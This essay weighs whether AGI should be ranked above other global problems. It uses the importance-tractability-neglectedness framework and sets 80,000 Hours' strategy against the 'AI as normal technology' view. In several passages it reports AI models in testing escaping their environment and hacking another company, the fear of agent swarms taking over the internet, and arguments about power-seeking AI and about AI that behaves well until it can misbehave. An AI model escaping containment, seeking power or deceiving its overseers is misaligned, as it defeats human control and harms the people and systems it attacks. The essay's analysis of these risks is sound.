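# How to assess whether AGI is the most important near-term issue

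## What it means to call AGI the most important near-term issue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some people believe preparing for it should take priority over work on every other problem, including poverty, disease and climate change. Others agree that AGI matters but rank it lower, and a few doubt that the term refers to anything one could prepare for. They disagree about facts and values, but they also use the same words for different claims. "Near-term" and "most important" each have two common meanings, so a person can accept that AGI is the most important near-term issue in one sense and reject it in another.

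### Near-term

An issue can be near-term because something may happen soon, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) is an example. The organisation, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, had covered many causes, but it narrowed its new work to AGI because it thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI within a decade.

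"Near-term" can also describe an issue that is hurting people today, and many who write about AI's present effects use the word this way. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe their earlier project as writing about the "present-day and near-term impacts of AI", in contrast to their newer work on AI's longer-term future. So if one person says that AGI is the most important near-term issue and another says that near-term harms matter more than AGI, they may never notice that they mean different things by "near-term".

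The two meanings also call for different evidence. Malaria is a present harm that researchers can measure. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts it at 2.7% of the world's ill health, based on data from 2013. Researchers can't measure harm from AGI because it does not exist, so the case for treating it as near-term rests on a forecast, which can be reasonable and still turn out wrong.

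### Most important

The most important problem might be the largest one, whose disappearance would improve the world most. Or it might be the one where an additional person or dollar would do the most good. Economists call that added good marginal value. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by marginal value, looking for those "where an additional person can have the greatest social impact", given how much effort already goes into each.

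Extra work on a large problem can have little value. Ageing contributes in some way to almost two thirds of global ill health, as 80,000 Hours notes, and only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its causes. But many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve, so another researcher might achieve little. Childhood immunisation, by contrast, works extremely well, so governments and large foundations already fund a great deal of it, which leaves less for a new donor to do.

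Who is asking also matters, even if a student, a donor, a government and a research field all agree that AGI is the largest problem in the world.

- The student is a gifted biologist whom computing bores. 80,000 Hours reckons that top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and that people who find their work demotivating have almost none. She may do more good by working on pandemics. Even after its turn to AGI, the organisation said that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.
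- The donor sends money, so his own talents hardly matter. He needs to know whether any group working on AGI can make good use of his next cheque.
- The government has hospitals to run and cannot pick a single issue. What it can do is insure itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares a minister who ignores the chance of early AI upheaval to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before.
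- The research field has thousands of members. If they all moved to one topic they would soon use up the best projects there, so the useful question is what spread of people over topics would be best, and in which direction the present spread should shift.

These four could give four different answers without disagreeing about a single fact.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for estimating marginal value splits it into three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project for choosing causes to fund. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, and 80,000 Hours adopted that version. It reads:

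**good done per extra person or dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness**

| Factor | Units | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (or scale) | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | How much better would the world be with this problem solved? |
| Tractability (or solvability) | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | How much of the problem would a given rise in effort solve? |
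| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar | How much does one more person or dollar add to what is already there? |

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra person or dollar.

Suppose, for illustration, that solving 1% of a problem is worth 1,000 years of healthy life, and that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.2% of the problem. If 500 people already work on it, one more person increases resources by 0.2%, which is worth 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40 healthy years. If 50,000 people already work on it, one more person increases resources by only 0.002%, which is worth 0.4 healthy years, even though the problem is just as large and as tractable.

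That calculation assumes that a 1% increase in effort solves the same share of the problem however many people are already working on it. This holds if returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources achieves as much as the last. If the amount solved is *S* = *k* ln *R*, where *R* is total resources, then one more unit of resources adds *k*/*R*, where *k* is the tractability and 1/*R* is the neglectedness. The calculation is misleading when returns are constant or rising. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder therefore proposed replacing neglectedness with a factor they call leverage, which is how much existing work raises or lowers the value of more work. The essay *Against neglectedness* criticises how 80,000 Hours defines solvability and neglectedness, and argues that the organisation gives neglectedness too much weight.

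The formula is also easy to misuse, even by accident. Narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so "combating malaria" will look better than "global health". Importance and neglectedness must also describe the same problem, which is easy to get wrong with AGI. Someone who counts every effect of AGI on civilisation under importance, but only the few specialists in catastrophic risk under neglectedness, has compared a very broad problem with a very narrow effort. AI companies also do a lot of work on making their products reliable. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and corrects for it by lowering the tractability score. This is fair as long as the assessor remembers to make the correction.

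Values affect the assessment mainly through importance. 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations, so it cares a lot about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the main test of an action's effect on long-run welfare is whether it raises or lowers this risk. A reader who cares mainly about people alive today can use a different measure of good in the same formula and may get a different ranking.

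The formula also helps to locate a disagreement. A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change its holder's conclusion. Suppose a donor funds bed nets and doubts that AGI will come this century. If a good argument for an earlier date would make her switch, the date is a crux for her. If she would keep funding nets because she sees nothing useful to fund on AGI, her crux is tractability, and arguing with her about dates would not change her conclusion. Both are empirical cruxes, which observation could in principle settle, unlike a value crux such as the belief that people not yet born count for little.

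In this debate, a timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which some stated level of AI might arrive, but people often reduce it to a single year. Ord remarks in his Forethought essay that academics may mean the median, while most listeners hear a deadline and think they can complain if it is missed.

### AGI and its neighbours

An AGI timeline needs to state what level of AI it refers to, because definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, gives a less demanding definition in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with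 a computer. He points out that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

**Strong AGI** is a more demanding standard. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines it as systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply. The definition matters because two groups who disagree sharply about AI's long-term future agreed on it. One group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast change, and the other is Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did.

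**Transformative AI** is defined by its effects, regardless of how the system scores on tests. Ord's examples include AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable. He prefers this threshold because plans and careers mostly need to produce results before the world changes that much.

**Superintelligence** is AI that surpasses human intelligence. People often confuse it with AGI, but Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

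None of these terms has a precise boundary. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain's upper slopes, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers in the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud and prepare for it, but as they climb, the air gradually turns hazier, and they can't say at which step they entered. Both concepts are useful for planning ahead, but less useful once we are in the haze, which is roughly where Ord thinks we are.

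Some think AGI is already here. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February, argues that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. It calls for judging AI as we judge other people, whom we credit with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and even though no one is perfect or masters every field. Erika Johnson, writing for the researchers' university, lists the tiers of evidence they use: adequate conversation, then expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, then revolutionary discoveries. The researchers argue that the best models have met the first two, and that the third can't be a requirement because few humans ever reach it.

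Philosophers quickly objected, many of them in comments on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, because a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers with no intelligence. Daniel Story pointed out that the authors use a definition based on what humans can do, but call it human-centred bias when critics ask for a body.

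Maudlin's point may well be right about intelligence, but it matters less for ranking problems. A look-up table that could do everyone's job would still put everyone out of work. Story's objection matters more, because a system that cannot act in the physical world will change less of it. Whether AI counts as AGI also depends on the measure used. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes a scale based on percentiles of human performance, whose creators say that AI has reached "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI.

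In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company's announcement of AGI, however defined, would give nobody a reason to act, because the effects depend on diffusion, the slow spread of a technology into actual use. Yet they accept in the Asterisk piece that things would not be normal if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade. Anyone ranking AGI against other issues therefore has to state which definition they are using each time. AGI is already here by Chen and colleagues' definition, though its arrival has settled very little about how dangerous it is. If the term means strong AGI, almost everything about the ranking is still open.

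### From specialist worry to public question

In the 1990s, when funding and hopes for AI were low, a small group of researchers used the term AGI to call for the field to aim at thinking machines again. Ben Goertzel, a member of that group, told Musser that people thought you were "a nutcase" for talking about it. The best-known statement of the worry about AGI is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025 and reached far more readers than their authors had expected.

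By September 2026 the heads of large companies were using the term AGI freely. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Caporal reports that 29 companies used AGI-related language in filings to the US financial regulator between January 2023 and mid-October 2026, 21 of them for the first time after June 2025. The subject has also reached government. In his weekly commentary *AI #197*, Zvi covers Huang's testimony before Congress and a joint statement by US security agencies on recent advances in code-breaking and cybersecurity.

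AI's abilities in late 2026 are impressive but uneven. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found by working with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. The AI researcher Yann LeCun responded to the excitement by saying that we still lack fully self-driving cars, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

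## The case for putting AGI first

80,000 Hours started out recommending work on global health. Its cofounder Benjamin Todd describes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* how looking for big, solvable and neglected problems took the organisation from there to pandemics, well before COVID-19, and to AI, well before ChatGPT. In 2025 it stopped most new work on anything else. The reasons it gave then, and has added to since, amount to five premises:

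1. AGI could plausibly arrive within the next decade.
2. Its effects, good or bad, would be larger than those of any other issue.
3. People can still influence how it turns out, but perhaps not for long.
4. Few people are working on that.
5. AGI would change the prospects of every other cause.

You can accept the conclusion without being certain of any of these claims. But any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and how much of the case still holds depends on which one is false.

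### What happens if a premise fails

AGI's arrival date affects AI's ranking less than one might expect. 80,000 Hours already ranked AI first in 2020, when, by its own account, most of its staff would have predicted a much later arrival. So if AGI were 40 years away, AI might still rank first, but there would be little reason to drop other work for it now. Very early work may also be worth less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

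The argument that AGI's effects would be very large starts from AI that does AI research. In May 2026 Todd told his colleague Zershaaneh Qureshi that once this works, each leading company could run the equivalent of about ten million researchers, and might make five years of progress in one. He likens the result to the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. On the good side, Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. On the risk of catastrophe, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues that people will probably build AI systems with long-term goals, that such systems may be inclined to seek power, that they could succeed in disempowering humanity, and that people might build them without enough safeguards despite the risk. Someone who gives each of these four claims a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with a 24%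 chance of catastrophe, which is still an enormous risk.

A reader who thinks AI systems will remain tools can reject that argument and still worry about who controls them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* also warns that a small group could use AI to gain unprecedented power over everyone else. If both dangers are small and the benefits modest, AI is like other major technologies, and work to reduce its harms has to be compared with work on malaria by measured results.

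The size of AGI's effects is a reason to work on it only if people can affect the outcome. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the odds of disaster are not fixed and depend on how developers train their systems, how well they can see what a system is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. 80,000 Hours adds that people have a chance to act before laws and norms settle. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a talk on the organisation's podcast, Luisa Rodriguez points to some successes: California now requires the biggest AI companies to report how they manage risks such as bioweapons, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let independent evaluators in. Rules and company practice can evidently change, though it is harder to know whether these changes make a catastrophe less likely. If the period of influence is long, people working on other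 problems, such as malaria researchers, may be able to finish their current projects before switching.

Few people work on AI risk, though the number depends on who is counted. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand focus on the most important challenges, far fewer than work on climate change. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives about 1,000 for alignment and control (getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them in check) and only tens for many other AI risks. This shortage is a reason to put AGI first, but it could end quickly. If the field grew tenfold, the next graduate might do more good elsewhere.

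The shortage of workers already looks worse than the shortage of money. Rodriguez says that "serious money" is waiting for good projects while many organisations cannot find the right people. Todd still recommends donating, and gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. That sounds more like a shortage of people, unless more money would let METR hire them.

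AGI looks like the issue to deal with first because of its effect on other causes. If AI makes engineered pandemics easier, or speeds up the search for a malaria vaccine, plans that ignore it may be badly wrong. But AI's effect on a cause can also be a reason to keep working on that cause. If a cure for malaria is ten years off, a bed net that keeps a child alive until then becomes more valuable, and a 30-year research programme less so. Todd advises people who want to focus on global health to think hard about how AI could help and how it might affect their work. If AGI would leave other causes much as they are, the case for putting it first has to rest on its direct effects alone.

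### What 80,000 Hours gave up

The 2025 decision meant that 80,000 Hours had to cut back on other work. It said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and less to build the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. It would probably publish no new articles on other topics for the foreseeable future. Old articles stayed online, and the job board kept listing other roles but set a higher bar for them. Staff would judge each project by how much it helped AI go better, so work on AI and bioweapons still qualified. The main practical reason for the decision was that 80,000 Hours had too few people to cover AI well and keep up with everything else.

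They called the change a bet that might not pay off. They acknowledged that it would leave other causes more neglected, which by their own formula makes those causes slightly better for someone else to work on. They invited others to start careers services for biosecurity and nuclear risk.

Readers who commented on the announcement thought it had overlooked some drawbacks. An organiser of a student group at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. Another reader wanted the AI work to have a separate name, so that the trusted 80,000 Hours name could still cover all causes. A third asked what would happen to the organisation's credibility if AI progress levelled off at a point that was impressive but not transformative. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they didn't think they had time to set up a new organisation. They accepted that their audience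 might shrink, but said their website did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. They were right to want to fix that, since an adviser who believes one problem is far more important than the rest should say so. But they could have said so and kept researching other careers, so honesty alone doesn't justify the whole change.

In its original announcement, the organisation called AGI by 2030 plausible. After January 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", and explained in a note that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gave neither period a majority. For example, 25% before 2030, 35% in the next five years and 40% later or never would fit the note. Later dates make training that takes several years more worthwhile, and make it less urgent to drop everything. The strategy stayed the same, which is reasonable because it only ever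 required AGI soon to be plausible. But a premise worded that loosely is hard to refute, so it matters that the organisation also said it would look for signs that the strategy was going wrong.

Its people have since given rather different advice. Discussing his 2026 book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, with Qureshi, Todd described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argued that not everyone needs to plan for the earliest AGI scenario, because a new graduate and a senior official have very different influence today.

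On 30 November 2026 Rodriguez asked people working on other important problems to stop and switch to AI safety, and to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thinks a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, when companies could have AI that is smarter than us in every way and that nobody can control or switch off. She borrows a calculation from Claire Zabel of the funder Coefficient Giving. If a year is left and switching takes three months, nine useful months remain, and waiting one more month loses over 10% of that time. With five years left, it would lose less than 2%. Rodriguez accepts that there may be more time than she fears, so her advice is best suited to people who already find the short timeline likely and could move quickly.

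### Future generations or people alive now

Some people put AGI first because it could cause human extinction, which would prevent all future lives. Under longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most, even a small reduction in that risk is very valuable. Others count only people alive now, and put AGI first because it could kill them.

Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If a thousand times as many people will live in the future as long as humanity survives, counting them raises the figure to about eight million. A malaria programme with the same budget might save 8,000 lives but could not save eight million.

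Commenters on the announcement by 80,000 Hours disagreed about whether putting AGI first requires longtermism. One held that anybody can care about extinction, but that making it the top priority probably requires longtermism or something like it, because the best work on factory farming and global health looks more cost-effective in the near term. Another guessed that campaigning for a pause in AI development might buy a year of healthy life for about a dollar, which would make it more cost-effective than almost anything else. A staff member thought the risks were high enough that the case doesn't depend on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, but that it may require some concern for future beings.

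For someone who counts only people alive today, the case for putting AGI first depends on AGI coming fairly soon, because most of those people will be dead by 2100. For a longtermist, the case can hold even if AGI comes later and the risk is smaller. The two may also favor different actions. If AI could soon cure most major diseases, each year of delay would mean deaths that could have been prevented, a loss that looks small only when compared with the whole future. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, writes that he feels this urgency personally. So a person can think AGI is the most important issue and still want it to arrive sooner.

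### What company leaders and staff said in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company's systems. A week later, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Its signatories include Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI's abilities could grow beyond anyone's understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research.

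Signatories did not have to want a slowdown right away. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi thinks the letter was skillfully written partly for this reason, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether it is time to act. It also means that the signatories agree on less than the number of signatures suggests.

They turned to government because no company wants to slow down alone. If one company slows down, its rivals overtake it and the race continues. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do.

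In September Amodei went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds AI systems, was starting to happen across the industry. He also cited OpenAI's July incident, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then coordinating among democratic countries, then seeking agreement with authoritarian ones. In November he suggested laws that would include speed limits on self-improvement, but he still considered a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable.

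Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported the September essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. But a White House accord later recommended steps similar to using outside evaluators, so a government can reject the general idea and still adopt part of it.

These statements are evidence that well-placed people think powerful AI is close, dangerous and possible to influence. But neither the letter nor Amodei's essays compare the importance of AI with that of malaria or climate change, so a signatory could give all her spare money to bed nets without contradicting herself.

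### The objection from commercial interest

Leaders of AI companies make money from AI, which is a reason to doubt what they say about it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf says the company is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and wants the government to make its rivals do the testing it already does. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei is not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also doubts that the outside evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that evaluators who work beside its staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply to join them. He says bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires them to be there.

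This is a good reason not to let Amodei design the rules, but it weakens the case for working on AGI much less. Karpf calls the current race among unregulated companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, and he wants tougher government enforcement. Someone who agreed with him about everything could still spend a career on AI, perhaps at a regulator.

Commercial interest can also bias different claims in different directions. A company that needs investors gains if they believe powerful AI is near, so its forecasts deserve some skepticism. It gains much less from admitting, as Amodei does of Anthropic, that its own models have been involved in incidents like OpenAI's. It may even have a reason to understate the danger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi observes that Amodei has to believe careful companies can make the risks acceptably small, because nothing else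 would justify Anthropic's strategy. A reader who distrusts the companies could reasonably end up more worried about AI than the companies are.

The staff letter is somewhat better evidence than an essay by one chief executive, because the people who signed it work for competitors that would gain from different rules. They still depend on the same industry for their pay, so a sceptic can ask how much of the case is left without insiders. 80,000 Hours listed insiders' views in 2025 as one of four supports for its claim about when AGI will arrive. The others were forecasts on the website Metaculus, an analysis by the research group Epoch of what might hold back larger AI models, and Convergence Analysis's review of the arguments for and against early dates. None of the three comes from a company that sells AI, though Qureshi, who wrote the review, was about to join 80,000 Hours.

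## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against treating AGI as an emergency. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they doubt that better AI will quickly transform the world or that people will lose control of it. Their case does not depend on distrusting AI companies or on progress stalling. They are expanding the essay into a book, according to *At a glance*, a list of their main essays. In September 2025 they planned to finish the book in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

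Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can and should keep control of, and they expect its largest effects to take decades to arrive. The word has misled some readers, but the two compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform mental work as earlier machines transformed physical work. When Mounk objected, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that something on that scale still feels "pretty abnormal", Narayanan replied that everyone should take AI seriously, and that this is why he and Kapoor spend their careers on it.

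### From a model to a changed economy

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a new model to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers develop a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations, customs and laws change to make the most of them. Narayanan's slides of the same title use software as an example: a language model, then a code editor built on it, then individuals making simple apps with the editor, and eventually "extreme personalization". A different factor limits the speed of each stage.

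Models improve quickly, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, and for most of the past decade they have relied on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An analysis of over a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't put much weight on this, because they think the rest of their argument would hold even if models improved arbitrarily fast.

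Turning a model into a product takes much longer when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But this took over two decades because safety limited how much the cars could drive at each step. Testing also misses problems that appear in real use. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect sepsis before the doctor does.

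People then have to find out what a product is good for, where it fails and how to rearrange their work around it. Releasing a chatbot to everyone on the same day doesn't make anyone learn this faster, and Narayanan and Kapoor think real use has grown much more slowly than the headline numbers suggest. AI companies have started to help with this stage. OpenAI engineers work with customers such as John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as personalised pesticide advice.

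The last stage is the least predictable, because it often requires many people to act together. Electric power did little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor's other example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology. The costs of not modernising it are enormous and well known, but better computers would not solve the problem.

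### Why better models need not bring faster change

Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the economy is held back by steps that AI does not speed up. Earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts, so what remains slow is usually slow because of regulation or something else that AI does not change. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, with two years to find the right molecule and eight for trials and approval. An AI that finds the molecule overnight cuts the wait to eight years, and a later AI that is a thousand times faster barely shortens it further. In some fields the gains also cancel out. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents faster, they may fight harder.

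"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the limits on AI's power lie largely outside the AI system. An AI that improves its own design would still need a laboratory, a licence and permission to run experiments on people. The paper adds that many of these limits should stay, because new knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires trying things out on people, and societies should not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

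Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when someone deploys it, so employers, regulators, courts and customers all get a chance to shape what happens. They therefore don't see a sudden jump in ability as an emergency in itself. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them warmed to the normal technology view. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these people might have misunderstood the view, because it never included a prediction that AI would stop improving. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against it. This is consistent, but it makes evidence about how people use AI a better test of the view than news about what models can do, including this year's results in mathematics.

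In OpenAI's July incident, models that were still in testing hacked another company, which challenges the claim that harms arise at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving a model tools and a possible route to the internet is already a form of deployment, and that failing to isolate it was an ordinary engineering mistake. But if so, deployment can happen inside an AI company, without the slow stages that are supposed to give everyone else time to react.

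They don't expect human work to run out either. Once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people move to tasks that machines can't do yet. So if AGI means AI that can do all economically valuable work, the threshold for it will keep rising as the valuable work changes. They predict that people will spend more and more of their jobs specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect their vehicles, look after their freight and deal with customers, and much of that is harder to automate than highway driving. In June 2026 they made a similar case about programmers in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

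### What they would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor think preparing for superintelligence can make a normal technology more dangerous. Anyone who fears an uncontrollable AI has reason to keep powerful models in few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what people and companies will do with AI, so they want to prevent any small group from controlling it. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Nonproliferation could also leave thousands of products dependent on the same model, so that one flaw affects them all, just as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

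"AI as Normal Technology" recommends **resilience**, a society's capacity to deal with harm from any source. Better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and tracking of who has access to dangerous materials would help protect against biological attacks. Defenders could also use AI to find and fix flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers exploit them. Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. Other proposals, such as encouraging companies to release open models that anyone can download, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

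*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, defends this advice. The journalist Derek Thompson had agreed with the normal-technology view about jobs but not about safety, and the paper concedes that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, because criminals can use a new model without the reorganisation that slows adoption in industry. Its case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. It points out that automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders have made good use of them even though anyone can get them. It accepts that early internet worms gave attackers an advantage for a while, and that AI might do the same.

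Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires, and they think this is partly why restrictions on AI companies look tempting. But if institutions are too slow to modernise air traffic control, they may also be too slow to protect hospitals, and restrictions might at least give them more time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a few months at most, because open models are only that far behind the best closed ones. If so, they say, investing in resilience should be the urgent priority.

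For similar reasons, "AI as Normal Technology" calls for control that works even if nobody solves alignment. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so the paper favors relying more on email filters than on training the model to refuse. It proposes giving AI systems only the access they need, making their actions reversible where possible, and having them stop automatically when something crosses a safety threshold. People would monitor the systems and step in when necessary, without having to approve every action.

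Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster that neither its developer nor its user intended, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that companies would put an AI in charge of anything important before it had worked reliably on smaller jobs. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI might also behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave. They regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and think AI can help detect it.

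Finally, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments help people adopt AI, because the benefits won't arrive automatically. Governments can train workers, publish more of their data and improve the electricity grid. They can also settle legal questions, as the US did in 2000 with a law that made electronic signatures valid and helped online commerce grow. Similarly, US rules for small drones in 2016 led to many more registered drones and certified pilots. But moving too fast can backfire. New York City's chatbot, for example, told businesses to break the law.

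Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, surveillance and the decline of the free press are far more important than an AI takeover. So someone who agrees with them could still choose to work on AI. But she would have to compare that work with work on malaria or climate change, without assuming that AGI comes first because everything else depends on it.

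### Scott Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied with his colleagues in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but Alexander, a doctor, says he and many of his medical colleagues already ask chatbots to check their treatment plans. The users who matter most to Alexander and his co-authors are governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves.

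An AI company needs nobody's approval to use its own models for research. Alexander and his colleagues therefore expect recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI so capable that today's arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that automation in AI research would probably increase gradually. Alexander and his colleagues replied that gradual change can still be very fast, just as Everest is steep even though it has no sudden jumps from one millimetre to the next. A company with superintelligence could also use it to overcome outside obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

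Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the same September 2025 guide that they had seen little need to discuss self-improvement because an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They also thought the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI. A year later, Amodei said self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, while Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies, published in August 2026, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Both claims could be true if AI can speed up much of the work but still needs people to decide what is worth investigating.

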